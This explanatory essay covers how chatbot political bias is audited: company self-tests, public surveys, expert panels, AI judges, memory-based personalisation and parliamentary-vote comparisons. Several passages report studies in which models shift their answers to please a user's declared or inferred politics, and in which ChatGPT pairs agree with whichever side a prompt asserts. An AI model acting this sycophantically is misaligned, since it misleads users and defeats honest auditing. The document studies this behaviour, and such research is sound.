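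Anthropic asks a model for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy, and checks whether the two answers are equally good. The prompts cover 150 topics and include stories and jokes as well as essays. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter.

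Anthropic's own test put two rivals nominally ahead of its models, which is somewhat reassuring. GPT-5 and Claude also agreed on 92 percent of the even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But the two AI judges could agree so often partly because they share an assumption, which is the situation Longino warns about.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, shows why that matters. It reports that Anthropic gave its newest Claude models a score of 99 percent in October 2026, and that the pages it consulted didn't state how many prompt pairs or which judge Anthropic used. The site wrote 36 pairs and used a judge from outside Anthropic, which rated two Claude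 models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the 99 percent, because the prompts were different and the sample was so small that even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge instead. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they showed people anonymised answers side by side and collected 180,126 evaluations, which anyone can download. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven companies' models. The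 perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

This survey is the closest of the four to a test with opposing panels, and its questions were mostly about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. Hall accepts that what people perceive as neutral may not be accurate. He also thinks surveys on this scale are too expensive to repeat regularly, and that AI models can't yet predict people's perceptions well enough to replace the surveys. In Free Systems he nevertheless argues that companies shouldn't judge their own models, for the same reason students don't mark their own exams.

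Forum AI, a company that Hall advises, tries to combine human judgement with speed. Its *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes long interviews in which experts explain how they would assess a political answer. The company turns their reasoning into criteria, has the experts test these on real answers, and revises them until the experts' scores are consistent. It then calibrates AI judges to the experts' scores and reasoning, and refers the hardest cases back to a bipartisan panel.

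Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* says that the AI judges reached 86 percent agreement with the experts' consensus. Almost a quarter of the 12,542 responses failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. In one pair of prompts, one stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok took the conservative position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without taking a side.

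Claude's results don't necessarily contradict its high score on Anthropic's test, because the two tests measure different things, on different versions of Claude. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when someone asks it a plain question about the economy. If opponents don't agree beforehand on which test measures slant, each side can cite the one it prefers.

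Forum AI's most alarming figure, that 90 percent of responses about the midterm elections were flawed, also combines several problems. A response could fail by leaning to one side, getting a fact wrong or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. Someone who sees only the 90 percent figure can't tell how many of the failures had to do with politics.

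Forum AI's method also differs from the shared procedure in a more basic way, because its judges aim for what the company calls the "central tendency" of expert judgement. If the Republican experts see a slant and the Democrats don't, a single consensus score hides the disagreement that a shared audit would report.

Declared political opponents seem never to have planned and run a published chatbot audit together, although a small one could have gone unnoticed. An exercise at Columbia University in January 2024 came fairly close. AI experts and a bipartisan group of election officials tested several chatbots on questions about voting and found that they often gave false or misleading answers (Fortune, 2024). But officials from both parties can look up where a polling station is, so they had much less to disagree about than they would have over abortion. Other audits, such as Rozado's, which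 the Manhattan Institute published, come from a single organisation.

### What a split result would show

Suppose the company and the conservatives finish their audit of 100 questions. These figures are invented:

| | Left panel sees a left slant | Left panel sees no slant | Left panel sees a right slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right panel sees a left slant | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| Right panel sees no slant | 0 | 0 | 12 |
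| Right panel sees a right slant | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both panels see a left slant in 34 answers and a right slant in six, and they disagree about the other 60.

The company has to stop calling its chatbot even-handed, because the panels agreed on a left slant in 34 answers and a right slant in six, far more than twice as many. Luck is a poor explanation, since a split at least this uneven would turn up only about once in 120,000 audits if an agreed slant were equally likely to go either way. That figure treats the questions as independent, and the evidence would be weaker if, for example, 20 of them were about abortion. The conservatives also have to withdraw their claim that most answers slant left, because the panels agreed on a left slant in only 34.

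Without the agreement, each side could have published a different headline from the same table. The right panel saw a left slant in 82 answers, while the left panel saw one in 34 and a right slant in 25. Averaging the panels would give a left slant in 58 percent of answers, a figure that neither panel accepts and that would change if either became stricter. The panels agreed on the slant of 40 answers, 34 of which they judged to lean left. That 85 percent applies only to those 40 answers, not to all of the chatbot's answers.

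The hardest answers to interpret are the 41 in which the right panel saw a left slant and the left panel saw none. The left panel may have missed a slant it agreed with, or the right panel may have mistaken unwelcome facts for politics. The count doesn't show which happened, but the two sides can go through the answers and separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. If a rater objects to a sentence about the medical risks of abortion, the two sides can check whether it is accurate. If a rater objects that the answer began with the woman and not the fetus, they can record the disagreement without trying to resolve it.

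Every answer struck at least one panel as slanted, which should worry the company whichever way the answers leaned. But the panels might have been too strict. OpenAI found that even the reference answers it had written to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score. The two sides could test for this by writing ten answers that both consider fair and mixing them, unlabeled, with the chatbot's. If the panels see a slant in those too, the problem lies at least partly with the panels or the scoring.

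It would also help to know whose questions produced the 34. If 16 came from the company's questions and 18 from the conservatives', the wording probably had little effect. If 33 came from the conservatives' questions, the chatbot may lean left mainly in reply to conservatives, which is a different finding but still worth knowing.

The audit would not measure how often people encounter slanted answers, because both sides deliberately picked contested questions. It also would not show where the slant came from.

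### Who counts as a challenger?

*Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) opens with a hard case for Longino's theory that science becomes more objective by including more standpoints. The South African president Thabo Mbeki publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS, which drew attention to a few researchers who denied it. The theory seems to imply that these dissidents should have been included, even though their view could have had disastrous effects on treatment. A chatbot audit would face the same problem if a Holocaust denier applied to be a challenger.

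The best rule would probably admit challengers based on how they are willing to work, not how extreme their opinions are. They should hold a declared view that opposes the designers', accept ordinary evidence on factual questions, and name in advance a result that would count against them. Someone who wants to ban all abortions can meet these conditions, but a Holocaust denier can't, because he has already rejected the documentary evidence. The rule isn't perfectly neutral, since people disagree about what counts as ordinary evidence, but it excludes far fewer people than a rule against "extremists" would. People who fail it could still submit questions, because even an unfair question can reveal how a chatbot behaves.

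Designers shouldn't pick their own challengers, since they would be tempted to choose mild ones. Organisations that oppose the designers' politics could nominate several people and let the company reject one or two, as lawyers can reject some jurors. If the designers declare no politics and promise neutrality, as most large companies do, the audit needs challengers from both left and right.

Who should rate the answers is a separate question, because experts and ordinary people may notice different things. Forum AI's experts include former Cabinet officials, former congressional leaders and national security veterans. A retired Republican official and a retired Democratic one may share unquestioned assumptions about trade or military alliances that many voters in both parties reject. Experts are better placed to check whether an answer about Iran is accurate, but ordinary voters are probably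 better judges of whether it sounds slanted to readers.

Auditors have interests too. Hall's argument that companies shouldn't grade themselves favours the company he advises, and he has disclosed paid work for Meta on unrelated matters. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to publish the raw ratings.

Challengers also need money. Dung observes that a small group of similar, profit-seeking companies does most of the leading research on alignment, and he wants more public funding so that people with different values can scrutinise it. Some of that funding could go to challengers. Otherwise, only those with a rich donor may be able to afford a large audit.

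### Countries with more than two sides

Two panels suit the United States better than Sweden, where eight parties sit in parliament. If each panel independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a fair answer, two panels would both accept it 81 percent of the time, but eight panels, one for each Swedish party, would all accept it only 43 percent of the time. A rule that all eight must agree would therefore reject most fair answers.

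In the Swedish study of writing tasks, the researchers compared the texts with each party's positions in the election campaign instead of using panels, according to Chalmers University of Technology. This method works with any number of parties and shows which ones a chatbot is closest to, but not whether a party's voters would consider an answer fair. A chatbot could agree with the Moderates on most issues and still describe their opponents respectfully.

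An audit could also group voters into panels by their view on each question instead of by party, since people who agree on taxes may disagree on nuclear power or migration. This would usually produce two or three panels per question, but it would require sorting the voters again for every topic.

Anthropic says its test focused primarily on current US debates. OpenAI began its own with American English and reports early signs that its five kinds of bias appear in other regions too. That may well be right, since a chatbot can give its own opinion or leave out a viewpoint in any country. But an auditor in Stockholm who knows the kinds of bias would still have to work out which viewpoints an answer should include.

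### Access to the system

Challengers can test a public chatbot without the company's permission, but they need its help with some steps. Only the company can keep an old version running or confirm which system prompt was in use. Outsiders also can't see what millions of people ask and what answers they get, so they can't check OpenAI's estimate about real traffic. As one compromise, the company could run the agreed scoring code on its own traffic while someone both sides trust watches. The challengers would get the totals without reading anyone's conversations.

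Companies haven't always welcomed outside auditors. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports that some had responded with lawsuits or with criminal charges under anti-hacking laws. It sets out three proposals from Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability:

- a national system for reporting incidents, which would help decide what to audit first
- an independent board to certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits
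- a legal right for certified auditors to get data from companies, with a regulator arranging the access

Raji also wanted to protect auditors from retaliation. She suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could run much of this because it already had powers to obtain information from companies. Most of her examples were of people an algorithm had harmed, such as a teacher who lost her job over an automated rating. She wanted outside auditors partly because they often represent the people affected and have no contract with the company.

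The right to data would solve the challengers' biggest practical problem. Certification is riskier when the subject is politics, because a partisan majority on the board could approve only auditors who share its views. Raji conceded that auditing had no professional code or agreed standard for a thorough audit, which would give such a board a lot of discretion. Dividing the seats equally between the parties would help, as would a rule that the board may check an applicant's competence and finances but not her opinions.

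Putting a government agency in charge carries a similar risk. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that evaluators should be independent of both the state and the companies. It notes that in early 2026 the Trump administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said his department's AI "will not be woke". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that Trump's order on AI bias draws on the government's own position on disputed matters such as diversity programmes. A progressive challenger would have little reason to trust a referee appointed by that administration, and conservatives would have little reason to trust one appointed by its opponents. It would be safer to limit the regulator to securing access and leave the scoring to the two sides.

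Companies don't need to wait for a law. Anthropic has said it wants to work with others in the industry to develop a shared standard for measuring political bias. It could invite its political critics to help write the test questions.

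## What can make such an audit misleading?

Opponents can agree on a plan, follow it honestly and still get a misleading result. The cause can be the questions and settings they choose, what the chatbot guesses or remembers about the person asking, or whoever marks the answers.

### Questions and settings

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey to the models behind six chatbots. Schaul explains that the newspaper used the developer interface and told each model to write no more than 30 words, to use language a ninth-grader could follow, and not to give "the essay" a title. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. The newspaper asked every question five times to check that the answers were consistent.

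The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The share was 70 percent for DeepSeek, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude, 40 for Grok and 7 for Gemini. GPT-5.5 backed single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college, and gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Gemini offered both sides 93 percent of the time, even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

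A critic then reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and was open about having a political worry. The critic thinks Trump is wrong that AI companies are pushing radical left-wing views, and feared that the article would help him pressure them into slanting chatbots his way. With the newspaper's own instructions, the critic got much the same results as the newspaper. They changed a great deal as the critic removed parts of the test:

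| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Without the instructions or "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the fringe questions only changed which answers were counted, unlike removing the instructions, which changed what the models wrote. The critic kept a question if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The question about conquering territory did not meet this standard. Judging from the percentages, the critic dropped 55 of GPT-5.5's 150 answers, 36 of which had given only left-leaning arguments.

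It's hard to fault a chatbot for not arguing for conquest, since most Republicans wouldn't either. But the critic chose the 30 percent threshold after the newspaper had published its results, and a lower threshold might have kept some of the one-sided answers in.

Mentioning both sides is also a low standard. A chatbot could describe both sides of every dispute and then recommend the left-wing policy each time. So the critic had two AI models score the answers more strictly, and found that 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed at least some leftward preference. For Claude the figure was 29.5 percent. GPT-5.5 presented arguments from both sides in 81.1 percent of its answers to those questions, so at least half must have presented both sides and still leaned left. Most of the lean was moderate. On a separate measure of overall position, only 10.5 percent of GPT-5.5's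 answers were solidly left-wing.

The newspaper showed that GPT-5.5 usually picks a left-leaning argument when limited to 30 words. The limit can't fully explain this, because Gemini fitted both sides into the same space. But the newspaper didn't show that ChatGPT's users get one-sided answers 80 percent of the time. The critic showed that they probably don't, at least on live disputes, but didn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. GPT-5.5 was further left than Claude in every version of the test, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than any single percentage.

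If the two sides had planned this test together, they could have run every question with and without the word limit and published both figures. They could also have agreed, before seeing any answers, on a rule for excluding questions, and defined how much attention an argument needs to count as presented.

They would also need to balance left-leaning and right-leaning questions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones in the Political Compass Test. A chatbot that agreed with everything would therefore score right of centre. Most chatbots still score on the left, so this flaw may have made them look less left-wing than they are.

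Headlines can also omit how testers treated refusals. In the Convovo study of the 2026 midterms, which told models to name a candidate, GPT chose Democrats 97 percent of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92 percent of the time. Both percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates, as 林 (2026) explains in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, but Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) presents Grok's figure as a share of its answers. GPT refused 313 of 1,437 times and Grok 375 times. With refusals and minor candidates included, GPT picked a Democrat 75 percent of the time and Grok picked a Republican 66 percent of the time. These are still large leans, but a reader would want both sets of figures.

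The same study shows why testers should change one setting at a time. Its leader, Parikh, attributed Grok's preference for Republicans to its web searches, since Grok rarely chose anyone without searching. But according to 林, the larger follow-up test without search also gave the models the candidates' names and parties, which the original question had left out. Seeing a list of names might make a model more cautious. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read, so they depended on the company to tell them what the text said.

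Auditors who use the developer interface may not be testing what the public uses. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the developer interface and the chat apps. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the gap between two successive versions of the model. Adding system prompts that people had published as the apps' own didn't reliably remove the difference. The tests covered knowledge, social bias and sycophancy, not party politics, so the gap on political questions could be larger or smaller. A sensible compromise is to run the full audit through the developer interface, repeat a random sample by hand in the app, and drop any claim about the app if the two disagree.

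### The chatbot's guess about who is asking

Even with identical questions and settings, a chatbot may answer two auditors differently because it has inferred who they are. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 by collecting 30,990 responses from six models to two political quizzes and 1,540 Pew survey questions. Because they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the Pew questions, they could measure which party's voters each model's answers were closer to.

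The researchers then repeated the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, adding one sentence to each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| What the asker revealed | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

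For a conservative, the share fell by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. For a progressive, it rose by only 10 to 17 points. The difference is partly because a model already at 75 percent can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by up to 75. Measured by distance from each party's voters, the average shift was about eight times as large for a conservative as for a progressive.

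Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were adapting their answers to a presumed asker even when the asker revealed nothing. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. On 30 very partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one this unnamed asker wanted to hear 75 percent of the time, close to the 87 percent for a declared progressive. If they are right, an audit that finds a left-leaning chatbot has partly measured the chatbot's attempt to please the kind of person it assumes is asking.

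Their own results suggest that a wish to please academics explains only a fairly small part of the lean. They also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey in the post. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, the retiree should have got clearly more conservative answers. The answers given to the retiree did move right, but only about a fifteenth as far as those given to a declared conservative. A simpler possibility is that models lean left by default and adapt when somebody announces a party.

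The extra sentence may also work partly as an instruction, since a model could take "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right. With only six models, though, a correlation that strong (0.80) would occur by chance about one time in 18.

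Whatever the mechanism, it can mislead auditors with opposing politics. Suppose a conservative and a progressive ask a chatbot the same 500 questions, after each honestly says who they are. The conservative might find it closer to Democrats on 30 percent of the questions and report that it leans right, while the progressive might get 90 percent and report that it leans left. Both would have recorded the answers correctly, but each would have seen the chatbot agree with their side more often than it does when talking to people with the opposite politics. A conservative who suspected a left-wing slant might therefore wrongly withdraw the complaint.

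Auditors can reveal their politics without stating them. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models news stories about 450 policy dilemmas, sometimes adding a description of the user's political type, a passage arguing for one side, or both. The two together usually moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. Some models responded more to the description and others more to the argument, so a model that ignores a user's party may still follow the user's opinion. An audit question that complains about "killing babies" or "forced birth" contains such an opinion, even if the auditor never mentions a party.

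To account for who is asking, auditors should put each side's questions to the chatbot in four ways: with no introduction, as an ordinary person with no stated politics, as a progressive and as a conservative. They should report all four results, because an average could be badly misleading. A chatbot that took the Democratic side on 80 percent of questions for progressives and 20 percent for conservatives would average 50 percent without having given either group a balanced set of answers.

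The two sides would also have to decide how their agreement should treat chatbots that adapt to their users' politics. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, some systems moved further towards one side's users than the other's, and a company could reasonably promise to avoid that. Whether a chatbot should adapt at all is harder to settle, and the auditors may have to report how much it adapts without agreeing on how much is acceptable.

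### What the chatbot remembers

Most people don't name their party when they ask ChatGPT a question, but it can draw on their earlier conversations. An audit run from a blank account misses any influence those conversations have on the answers. Researchers at Princeton therefore used people's own accounts, as the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes.

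Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers about their politics but didn't tell ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about the candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. It asked every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

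Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that two answers without memory typically differ by 0.8 points, and that an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.9. Only the extra 0.1 is an effect of memory, and the researchers found an effect of roughly that size. The answers also moved towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

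This is a small effect on a seven-point scale, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only two of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes them as saying that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

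A small average can hide large changes for a few people. If memory moved the answer by three points for one user in 30 and did nothing for the others, the average would be only 0.1. The researchers show one such case, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer about the Senate race scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democrat. However, one pair of answers isn't enough to tell how much of that change was chance.

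The researchers say their preliminary numbers may change. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access a user's name and rough location, so the experiment may understate how much ChatGPT personalises its answers. People who agree to install a researcher's extension also may not be typical users.

Even so, the Princeton result is probably a better guide to everyday use than Törnberg and Schimmel's. Törnberg and Schimmel found very large shifts using multiple-choice questions and an explicit declaration of party, while the Princeton team found a small one using open questions and whatever ChatGPT had gathered from ordinary conversations. The two teams used different models and scales, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. But auditors who reported only tests like Törnberg and Schimmel's would probably exaggerate how differently AI systems treat Republican and Democratic users in practice.

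A shared audit could copy the Princeton design on a smaller scale. Each side could recruit, say, 50 volunteers from its own supporters. They would run the agreed questions in their own accounts and, as the Princeton participants could, remove personal details before handing over the answers. These results would be hard to reproduce exactly because the volunteers' histories would keep growing. The two sides should therefore use them only to check the main results from blank accounts, and agree beforehand how large a difference would make the main results unreliable for real users.

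### Who marks the answers

An audit with thousands of answers almost has to use an AI model as a judge, and how well that works depends on the judge's task. In the Washington Post test, an AI model sorted answers by whether they contained left-leaning or right-leaning arguments, and it agreed with the reporter 98 percent of the time. In the critic's replication, two stronger judges disagreed more often when the answers were longer. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge gave credit for "both sides" when an answer mentioned right-leaning ideas but barely took them seriously, and the other didn't. The scoring rule was unclear, so better judges wouldn't have fixed the problem.

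Judging how far an answer leans is even harder, for people as well as machines. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared an AI judge with human experts using F1, a score that reaches 1 only if the judge catches every real case and raises no false alarms. The judge scored 0.86 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.79 on which way it leaned. But the experts' own agreement on the direction of the lean was only 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The F1 scores measure how well the AI judge matched a consensus that the experts reached only after settling their differences, so the scores can't show whose view of the disputed answers was right.

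Agreement among AI judges is even weaker evidence that they are right. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from across the range of political leanings its researchers had observed in models, with a version of Grok on the right, one of Claude in between and one of GPT on the left. The judges agreed closely, at 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale like the one used for the experts. The researchers then had them score three test answers, with positive scores meaning left. The left-leaning answer averaged +50 and the right-leaning one −62, but the balanced one averaged +15.5, which is left of center.

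Three judges with different leanings all placed a balanced answer to the left of centre. Critics of left-leaning judges might expect the opposite, since a judge that regarded left-wing views as normal would presumably score a balanced answer as slightly right-wing. If these judges also place other answers too far left, they will exaggerate a chatbot's left slant. But there was only one balanced answer, and the people who wrote it may have leaned left without noticing.

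A judge's own politics may also affect its ratings. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* had four models score one another and describes GPT-4.1 as the most left-leaning in both its answers and its judgements, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. People aren't neutral judges either, since Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did in the survey Harrison reports.

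A high accuracy figure can hide an AI judge's slant. Suppose a chatbot gives 40 answers that slant left, 40 that slant right and 20 that don't slant. The judge recognises all 20 unslanted answers and 38 of the right-slanted ones, but only 28 of the left-slanted ones, and marks the rest as unslanted. It gets 86 of the 100 answers right, but it reports 28 left-slanted answers and 38 right-slanted ones, so a chatbot that slants equally often each way appears to lean right. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) therefore advises researchers to check a judge's errors separately for each kind of answer, using a sample that people have labelled, rather than rely on average accuracy.

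Some researchers have found ways to test whether a judge's politics affect its scores. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to assess invented war crimes and other violations of international law. Each scenario came in two versions with the attacker and victim swapped, such as Russia attacking Ukraine and Ukraine attacking Russia. Claude then scored how differently each model had treated the two countries. To check Claude, the researchers had it rescore some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and the scores changed little. They also had an AI judge from another company rescore every pair, and asked two people to score 50 pairs without seeing the AI's scores.

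Any two long answers will differ somewhat, so they also measured how much a model's answers changed when they only reworded the opening sentence, a precaution that political audits often lack. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that difference, on a scale from 0 to 15. Without this comparison, they would have counted a good deal of ordinary inconsistency as bias.

Auditors could hide party names from a judge in the same way, though this wouldn't help much with abortion, where the arguments themselves reveal the side. An AI judge that is good at spotting a left-wing answer may also be much worse at measuring sycophancy, or how far a chatbot shifts its answer to please a user. Fu and colleagues used three judges, which ranked the models' ordinary answers very similarly (correlations of at least 0.91). When the judges measured how far an answer shifted after the user revealed both an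 identity and an opinion, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.76.

In a shared audit, the left and right panels would remain the standard, and an AI judge would only extend their work. Both panels could rate the same few hundred answers, and the auditors could then calculate how often the judge detects left and right slant in answers where the panels agree on it. If it detects 95 percent of right-slanted answers but only 70 percent of left-slanted ones, the auditors should correct the totals or choose another judge. Excluding judges made by the company under audit would also be sensible. The Princeton team used an OpenAI model as one of its two judges of ChatGPT, which is less worrying than using it alone, but a skeptic could still object.

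### Can outside records replace the judges?

Auditors could avoid judges by comparing a chatbot with existing records, such as votes in parliament. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the motions' introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against what remained. On the Spanish motions, a model could also abstain. They then compared each model's votes with those of each party.

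The researchers also estimated where the models stood on economics and on social and cultural questions. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties on both, so the researchers worked out a formula that predicts those ratings from a party's votes and applied it to the models' votes. In all three countries the models clustered around the centre-left on economics and away from right-wing conservative parties. Their cultural position was less consistent. They were close to the progressive parties in Norway but nearer to moderate or mildly traditional ones in the Netherlands.

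This method has advantages for opponents who distrust each other. Nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds fair. Neither side can write loaded questions, because the researchers aim to include everything parliament voted on in a given period. Both sides can also check the parties' votes in the public record.

But a vote shows very little of what a chatbot does. The models could only choose a side, even if they would normally set out both cases. They were also small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so their votes may be a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The map is also less certain than it looks, because the formula was fitted to at most 15 parties per country and a model can combine positions in ways that no party does.

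Parliamentary votes, too, reflect more than political belief. A governing party may vote against a motion it likes because the opposition proposed it, or support one it dislikes to keep a coalition together. A chatbot given only the motion's text lacks this context. If a parliament's left-wing parties propose more motions than its right-wing ones, a model that tends to agree with whatever it is shown will look left-wing, just as such a model looks right-wing on the Political Compass.

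Surveys avoid the problem of party tactics. Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison with Pew's respondents shows which party's voters a model resembles, and Americans could use it without treating Congress as a guide to public opinion. But the surveys date from 2017 to 2021, and both parties' voters may have changed their minds on some questions since then. A chatbot could appear to move left only because Republican voters had moved right.

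The midpoint of a parliament or a survey also doesn't show where a fair answer about abortion would lie. The two sides could still check their panels against a voting record if they agree beforehand on the country, the years and how to treat abstentions. If both panels see a left slant and the chatbot also votes with the left, the company can't easily blame the raters. If the panels see a left slant but the chatbot's votes fall in the middle, the auditors should check whether the slant lies in how the chatbot explains an issue, which a yes-or-no vote can't show.
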